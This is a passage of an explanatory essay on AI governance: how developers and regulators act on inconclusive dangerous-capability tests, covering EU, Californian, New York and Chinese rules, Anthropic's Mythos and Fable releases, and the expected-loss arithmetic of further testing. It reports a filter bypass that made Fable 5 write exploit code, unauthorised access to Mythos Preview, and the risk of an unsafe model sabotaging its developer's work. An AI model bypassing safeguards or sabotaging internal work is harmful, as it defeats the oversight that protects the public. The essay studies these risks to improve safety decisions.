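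Mowshowitz is harsher about the thresholds, and now takes them "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expects the developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but below the threshold, the developer would probably treat it as having crossed. Good judgement may produce good decisions in both cases, but an if-then commitment was meant to bind the company before it knew the result. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending.

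The July revision is a mild example. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable, and Anthropic published its reasons. But it clarified what counts as a doubling just before it had to report whether one had occurred. A developer could avoid suspicion by applying each new definition only to models it has not yet assessed, or by reporting the verdict under both the old and new wording.

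Anthropic concedes that developers asked for a "strong argument" may disagree about what makes one strong. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer judge their own company's case.

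## What AI laws require developers and regulators to show

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now test a developer's model itself instead of relying only on the company's judgement. It can also ask the company to withdraw the model and fine it if it refuses. California requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and New York will soon do the same. China requires companies to pass set tests before they offer a chatbot to the public.

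### Which models face Europe's strictest duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that the models' advanced abilities could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, a developer can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. The developer carries the burden of proof, so the heavier duties stay in place if the evidence is inconclusive.

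The duties are less definite. The legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe, and no official has to approve a release. A developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. One that follows neither the code nor a later European standard has to show that it complies in another adequate way. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

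### The Code's rule for accepting risk

That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a clear rule for release. For each major risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, much like capability thresholds, based mainly on what models can do. At least one tier must be one that its model has not reached. The signatory then determines whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must include a safety margin because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its ability, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

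A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it finds that they are not, or cannot tell, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must do the same if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

Ashgrove could not have called its biology risk acceptable based on its first trial. It could still have released the model with filters and monitoring, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, if a new assessment found the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it would have had to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision in detail, describe the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The outside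 reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case wanted it to include a similar list.

Although the Code's default is strict, its standard of proof is loose. It does not define "acceptable", and it lets developers describe a risk as "moderate" without estimating a probability. Two companies with identical test results could therefore choose different tiers and margins, reach opposite verdicts, and both follow the Code. One recital endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but only to recommend that developers consider current trends when identifying risks. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission can still disagree with a signatory's verdict.

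### What the Commission has to establish

The European Commission needs stronger grounds for some measures than for others, as American police do. Its main powers come from Articles 90, 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act, and from Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out the procedures.

| Measure | Grounds required |
|---|---|
| Alert from the Commission's scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk |
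| Official tests of a model | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for stronger safeguards | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an official evaluation |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Emergency order, including a bar on release | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a "prima facie" (at first sight) finding that the developer broke the Act |
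| Fine | Finding that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Developers have to produce evidence, but the European Commission has to make the case against them. Its officials can demand as much access to a model as the company's own staff have, including its weights, and can make the company switch off any logging of what they do. A company that refuses access can be fined. The Commission can start testing a model merely because it has too little information, whereas the EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests of an existing chemical under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act.

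Article 93 of the EU AI Act is vague about the grounds for a recall. The Commission needs a serious concern from an evaluation before it requests safeguards, but the article sets no such condition for a recall, which is a harsher measure. EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so a developer could object that safeguards would have been enough. Asbestos companies won with a similar argument in the United States in 1991, although the statute in that case explicitly required the least burdensome adequate measure.

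An emergency order requires an apparent breach of the Act as well as a danger. If Ashgrove had followed every rule and its model still looked dangerous, the Commission might lack grounds for an order. In practice, though, a serious danger will often suggest that the developer failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act does not express the standard of proof as a probability. In competition cases, EU courts give companies the benefit of the doubt when the Commission fines them, and they may do the same for fines under the AI Act.

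The Commission has started to use these powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

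Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. If they did nothing else, they could run about 14 studies at once, each the size of METR's study of Anthropic. The staff shortage may therefore be less severe than it seems, if the unit can hire people as experienced as METR's.

### How one phrase changed SB 1047

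In 2024, California legislators tried to hold AI developers responsible for the results of their safety work. An early version of Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. In August, legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

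Accountants use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence that something is true, so the early bill would have required confidence about the risk itself. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, describes how a sensible developer would behave, and a developer can meet it while still unsure whether its model is dangerous.

After its first trial, Ashgrove could not honestly have given reasonable assurance based on the model's lack of ability. Whether it had taken reasonable care would have depended on its precautions. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose Ashgrove's model has a 2% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model would do $200 million of expected damage without a certain safeguard. The expected loss is 0.02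 × $200 million, or $4 million. Leaving out the safeguard would be careless if it cost $2 million but not if it cost $20 million, even though the model would be equally likely to be unsafe.

The change also affected the burden of proof. A developer gives assurance by making a positive case, while someone who sues for carelessness normally has to prove it. The amended bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state's attorney general would have had to prove that risk in court.

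### Publication and honesty under SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed a state-commissioned report that emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law would not cover a developer that achieved the same abilities with less computing power, though a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

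A large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before a release. By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which matters for systems that are never released to the public, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

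SB 53 doesn't require anyone to show that the model is safe. It would let Ashgrove release the model after an inconclusive trial if Ashgrove's own framework allowed it and Ashgrove described the result honestly. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. If Ashgrove announced that its first trial had shown "no meaningful help", the attorney general could point out that the interval ran up to 27 points, well above the company's own 15-point margin. Even if Ashgrove had made the statement in good faith, it would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable.

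The attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Penalties depend on the seriousness of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) confirms that a developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework. In California civil cases, the party bringing the claim usually has the burden of proof and must meet it by a preponderance of the evidence. The state would therefore probably need to show only that a developer more likely than not broke its own rule or misled the public, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous.

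A vague framework that calls for "holistic judgement" is harder for the attorney general to enforce than one that ties each verdict to an interval and a margin, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments. It also lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version, with reasons, up to 30 days later. Ashgrove could in principle loosen a rule, release its model and explain the change afterwards.

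The fines are also small. If withholding a model would cost Ashgrove $20 million, a $1 million fine would not change its decision, though bad publicity might. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the originals for five years. Investigators or a court could therefore later examine material that the public never saw.

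### New York and the federal government

New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it.

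*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish and follow their own frameworks, as in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's financial regulator also gets broad power to write rules under the act. It might require more precise frameworks, which would make violations easier to prove.

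Federal policy has so far partly opposed these state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. In November 2026 the federal government was still working out how to regulate frontier AI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.

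### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators set numerical standards that AI services must meet before release, though these mostly cover what a chatbot writes. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can refuse to accept a filing, so in practice an accepted filing works like a licence.

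Technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, specify the tests. A company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit restricts false alarms, which few safety rules do. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and similar matters, and do not measure how much a model helps novices make weapons.

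The company bears the burden of proof, and a service that fails stays off the market. But the test has no guard band, which is a margin added to the pass mark to allow for chance. A model that gave acceptable answers 89% of the time, just below the required 90%, would still reach 900 out of 1,000 by chance in about 17% of tests. The refusal test would also be far too weak for dangerous requests, because a model could answer 15 out of 300 and still pass.

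### Proof before release, self-set rules and liability

| Rule | Who has to show what | Standard | Effect of Ashgrove's first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer: the risks are acceptable | Developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | No release until safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| SB 1047, early version | Developer: its protocol prevents unreasonable risk | "Reasonable assurance" | No release without convincing safeguards |
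| SB 53 | State: the developer broke its framework or misled the public | Preponderance, by California's usual rule | Release, if the framework allows it |
| Chinese filing rules | Company: its service passes set tests | At least 90% acceptable answers, among other marks | None, because the tests cover other risks |

Of these approaches, only requiring proof before release can stop a dangerous model before it does harm, which matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights. It also gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. But lawmakers must decide what counts as proof while the science is still changing. The EU Code avoids much of this difficulty by letting developers choose their own criteria, but this also makes them the first to judge their own models.

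Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The Carnegie report defends California's approach as a response to this problem. SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence can then guide stricter laws. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step, and want California to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

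This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any. The people who wrote the report also have close ties to those they write about. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

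Holding developers liable after harm does not require agreement on tests in advance. Someone injured by a model can sue, and the court can examine what happened. Developers who expect to pay for the damage also have a reason to take the public's losses into account. In an ordinary American negligence case, however, the victim must prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. If an attacker used Ashgrove's model, the company could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere.

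The EU is making such cases easier to prove. Its revised product liability law covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption resembles the adverse inference in the jewel case, and it gives developers a strong reason to keep good records of their tests.

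Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay for $200 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent an attack on that scale. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy.

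## Choosing what follows an inconclusive result

Lawsuits and insurance cannot make up for a catastrophe, so Ashgrove has to choose a response to its inconclusive trial before anyone gets hurt. If it released the model as planned, it would be treating the result as a pass. It has five main alternatives, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
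| Block the release | The harm would be grave and nobody could undo the release | All the model's benefits, including help for defenders | Officials or rivals stop a model on thin evidence |
| Treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards | The safeguards already exist and work | Refusals of harmless requests, and running costs | The developer calls weak safeguards sufficient, or never settles the question |
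| Release to limited users or for a limited time | Vetted users would benefit a lot, and the developer can watch them and withdraw the model | Delay for everyone else, and a risk of leaks | A "preview" grows into a full release that nobody approved |
| Test further, with a deadline | An affordable test could change the decision | Delay, and the price of the test | The developer repeats the test until the model passes |
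| Escalate to an independent decision-maker | The developer has a conflict of interest, or outsiders would bear the losses | Time, and scarce expert staff | Executives avoid responsibility, or pick a friendly judge |

There is no established rule for choosing among the possible responses to an inconclusive result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists acting on partial or negative test evidence among the unsolved problems. But developers and the US government tried several of these responses in 2026, many of them on one family of models.

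### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept it from the public and gave it to a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could fix their own software first. Anthropic had little doubt about the model's ability but had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse by the public.

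Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic had also reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75 of them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days to avoid helping attackers, so Anthropic had a good reason for much of this secrecy. But outsiders could not tell how much the limited release had improved anyone's security.

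The restriction also failed to keep out a handful of people in a private online forum, who got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they had been using it regularly.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was already on general release, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

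However, the public did not get all of GPT-5.5's abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary version refuses to write code that exploits a known flaw. Vetted defenders can get that code to test their own systems, and a smaller group can try it on live systems with permission. This arrangement lets a developer reach different decisions for different users. Refusing a hospital's security team does more harm than refusing a stranger, and the team is less likely to misuse the answer.

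Anthropic released its own model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which is for vetted users only, is the same model without some of the filters. Anthropic reported that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, and that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of trying. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one after only a brief test.

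Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a release. It had been working on its safeguards for months, so they may well have improved. But its only condition for wider access was that they be "far stronger", which was too vague for anyone outside the company to check.

Anthropic learned more about defence than about misuse from the limited release. Vetted defenders do not attempt what criminals would, so the evidence that the filters worked came from red-teamers. A developer planning a preview should therefore decide what it wants to learn from it.

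In biology, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed and narrowed its safeguards later. Its older filters blocked only a small set of requests about weapons, and it was "no longer certain" that this was enough, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August it retrained the filter and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company estimated that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That choice hurt professional biologists, because Fable still did not answer their requests about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

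### When the government decides

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's filters and made the model identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

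Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It had an obvious interest in that finding, but outside experts also criticized the order. Alex Stamos of Stanford University said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Officials lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that stopped the reported trick more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

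Blocking first can be right when a problem might be severe and nobody has assessed it yet. Here, a comparison with weaker models could have shown whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and setting a deadline of a few days for it might have shortened the block.

OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. It released the model to about 20 approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sol was below OpenAI's risk threshold, but the company gave "uncertainty" about unforeseen risks as one reason for a phased release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

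One good reason to give officials the decision is that they do not lose revenue when they say no. But they were working under an executive order from early June, and its voluntary vetting process of up to 30 days was still unfinished. Without settled criteria, officials who approve customers one at a time could reward friendly companies and punish others. Some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the need for closer scrutiny, according to O'Brien's updated story, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

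Voluntary review has the opposite weakness, because a developer can stop asking for it. Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### Is another test worth the wait?

Decision theory can show whether a further test is worth running. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is unsafe. It assigns a loss of 100 units to clearing an unsafe model and a loss of 1 unit to withholding a safe model for six months. Clearing the model now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. Withholding it has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95 units, so without more evidence the developer should withhold it.

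Now suppose that a one-month test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. The developer will release the model if it passes and withhold it for the full six months if it fails. The expected loss has three parts:

- An unsafe model passes: 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.50
- A safe model passes, but a month late: 0.95 × 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.14
- A safe model fails: 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

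The total is about 0.74, which is 0.21 less than the loss from withholding. If a unit is $20 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $4 million for the test. Each further month of testing would add about 0.14, so the test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about two and a half months, which the developer can use as its deadline.

A less accurate test can be worthless. If the test is right only 80% of the time, releasing the models that pass leads to an expected loss of 1 from unsafe models alone, which is more than the whole loss from withholding. The developer should then withhold the model even if it passes, so the result doesn't affect the decision. The test is worth running only if its accuracy is above about 86%.

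The kind of error matters even more than the average accuracy:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Clear now | 5.00 |
| Withhold for six months | 0.95 |
| Follow a test that is right 90% of the time | 0.74 |
| Follow a test that is right 80% of the time | 1.32 |
| Follow a test that catches 98% of unsafe models and passes 80% of safe ones | 0.42 |
| Follow a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and passes 98% of safe ones | 1.17 |

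The last two tests are equally accurate on average, but only the first of them is worth running. When a false clearance is much worse than a false alarm, a developer should choose a test that rarely misses danger, even if it often flags safe models as dangerous.

These figures assume nobody uses the model during the test. If Ashgrove's staff already use it, an unsafe model could do damage in the meantime, for example by sabotaging the company's work. If an unsafe model would do 2 units of expected damage a month inside the company, that adds 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, to the loss from testing, raising it to 0.84. Testing while staff keep using the model is still better than withdrawing it from everyone for six months. At 20 units a month, the total rises to 1.74, and the company should stop its staff from using the model until the test is over, unless the loss from stopping would exceed the 1 unit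 of expected damage avoided. Outsiders can seldom check whether developers make this calculation. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that little is known about how they decide to do so.

### Should "inconclusive" mean no?

A simple rule would block every release after an inconclusive result. Its main advantage is that it rewards developers for producing evidence. If Ashgrove's model is harmless, raising the number of volunteers from 40 to 116 per group raises the chance of a pass from about 43% to 80%. For a company that would lose $20 million by withholding the model, those 37 percentage points are worth about $7.4 million, probably far more than the extra volunteers would cost. If an inconclusive result meant release, the larger trial could only hurt the launch team, by making a fail more likely if the model is dangerous.

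Critics of the rule point to the benefits that people would lose. If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away entirely, its partners would not have used it to find those 10,000 flaws, and attackers with a similar model might have found some of them first. Supporters reply that a "no" can block the planned release without blocking every use. Giving defenders limited access kept most of the benefit.

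The critics' argument about less careful rivals is harder to answer. If a similar model is already available, withholding one more prevents little harm, and the developer should count only the additional damage as the loss from a false clearance. But this applies only if the rival's model is as dangerous in the form people can use, and GPT-5.5's public version had filters. Two developers could also each cite the other's plans and both release. Someone other than the developer should therefore confirm that the rival's model exists and that its safeguards are weaker.

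Developers may also be unable to show that a model stays below some thresholds. If Ashgrove's model raises novices' success by 10 points, the company would need about 1,100 volunteers per group for a good chance of a pass. Refusing release after an inconclusive result would then amount to a ban, and developers would stop paying for tests, as chemical companies did. Ashgrove therefore needs to be able to earn approval through its safeguards. Requiring further safeguards before release is reasonable, but requiring proof that the model is harmless is too strict.

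### Does reversibility settle it?

A middle position is to make the response depend on whether the developer can undo the release, as Anthropic did by switching off Fable 5. In the earlier example, suppose the developer releases the model immediately but watches for misuse, and withdraws an unsafe model after only 10 units of damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, which is lower than the loss from waiting for the one-month test. This assumes the developer always notices the danger in time. If it notices only half the time, an unsafe model does 55 units of damage on average and the expected loss is 2.75, nearly three times the loss from withholding. Monitoring would have to catch about 95% of unsafe models in time to do better than the test.

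Few developers could show that their plan for withdrawing a model would work. Unauthorised users had apparently been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when the press reported it. Switching off a model also doesn't erase what people have learned from it or repair systems they have already broken into. Withdrawal gets harder as customers grow to depend on the model, because executives then have more to lose.

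A limited release is easier to reverse than a full one, which is a good reason to prefer it, but this doesn't justify releasing a model without reliable monitoring. The response to an inconclusive result should depend on how much harm an unsafe model could do before someone notices and stops it. Published weights can't be recalled, so nobody could stop the harm partway, and an inconclusive result should normally block publication.

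### Rules against abuse

A developer that dislikes a verdict can redefine the test, repeat it or leave the question unresolved, so it needs rules that it cannot change afterwards.

A developer should set its safety margins before testing, both for the model's ability and for its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave safety margins out of their thresholds. The dispute over Fable 5 shows why safeguards need them too. Nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before a model should come off the market, so officials could treat a bypass that Anthropic called minor as an emergency. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale that would score a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

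The developer should also state the default in advance, in terms that need no interpretation, such as "no biology answers until the board's safety committee approves the filters." "We will take appropriate precautions" is too vague to count as a default.

Repeat tests need a limit, because a model exactly at the harm margin has a 5% chance of passing one trial but nearly a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer that repeats a trial should require stronger evidence from the repeat and publish every trial, including any it abandoned. It can still use the data to decide when to stop, but stopping when an estimate is precise is much safer than stopping when it is favourable. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

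When a company publishes its reasons for a decision, outsiders can see whether it treats similar cases alike. It should also publish the evidence against the decision and any dissent by the safety team.

Every verdict should have an expiry date. After the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that did better and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A verdict on the first version would have been out of date before the public had access to either version. Restrictions should expire too, or a precaution such as Fable 5's biology block could become permanent because nobody has to justify keeping it.

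Finally, someone should score verdicts later, as researchers score firearms examiners. Anthropic did this for some of Mythos Preview's judgements. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094, or 62%, were serious. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but a developer can make predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within 90 days. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. If Ashgrove gave a jailbreak a 10% chance and somebody found one, it would score 0.81.

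### Ashgrove's decision record

Ashgrove can apply all these rules on one page. The record below covers its first trial and assumes a loss ratio of 1:100.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model raises novices' success on the stand-in task by less than 15 percentage points |
| Burden and standard | The launch team must show a 90% interval wholly below 15 points; margin fixed before the trial |
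| Evidence | 12 of 40 succeeded with web search and 16 of 40 with the model; interval −7 to +27 points |
| Verdict | Inconclusive, leaning towards some help |
| Main doubts | Volunteers may try less hard than attackers; the stand-in task may be harder or easier than the real one |
| Default, named before the trial | Treat the threshold as crossed |
| Response | Release on Ashgrove's servers only, with hazardous biology blocked; weights stay private |
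| Conditions for release | 30,000 independent hazardous requests with no failure; no universal jailbreak found by an outside red team |
| Internal use | Same filters for staff, with logs that the safety team reviews daily |
| Further test | One new trial with 147 people per group, due in 90 days; a pass requires a 95% interval below 15 points because this is the second try |
| If that trial is inconclusive | Safeguards stay; no third trial without approval from an outside reviewer |
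| Withdrawal | Within 24 hours of a confirmed universal jailbreak for hazardous biology |
| Decision-maker | The board's safety committee, with no member from the launch team; dissent attached |
| Publication | Full record on the day of release, except details of the task |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if Ashgrove updates the model or connects new tools; without a new decision, access ends |
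| Predictions to score | 50% that the second trial passes; 10% that outsiders find a universal jailbreak within 90 days |

If the model is harmless, it has about an 80% chance of passing the second trial. If the true effect is 10 points, the chance is only about 15%, and Ashgrove will probably have to keep its safeguards. The launch team knows this before the trial starts, so it has a reason to improve the filters instead of waiting for a better result.
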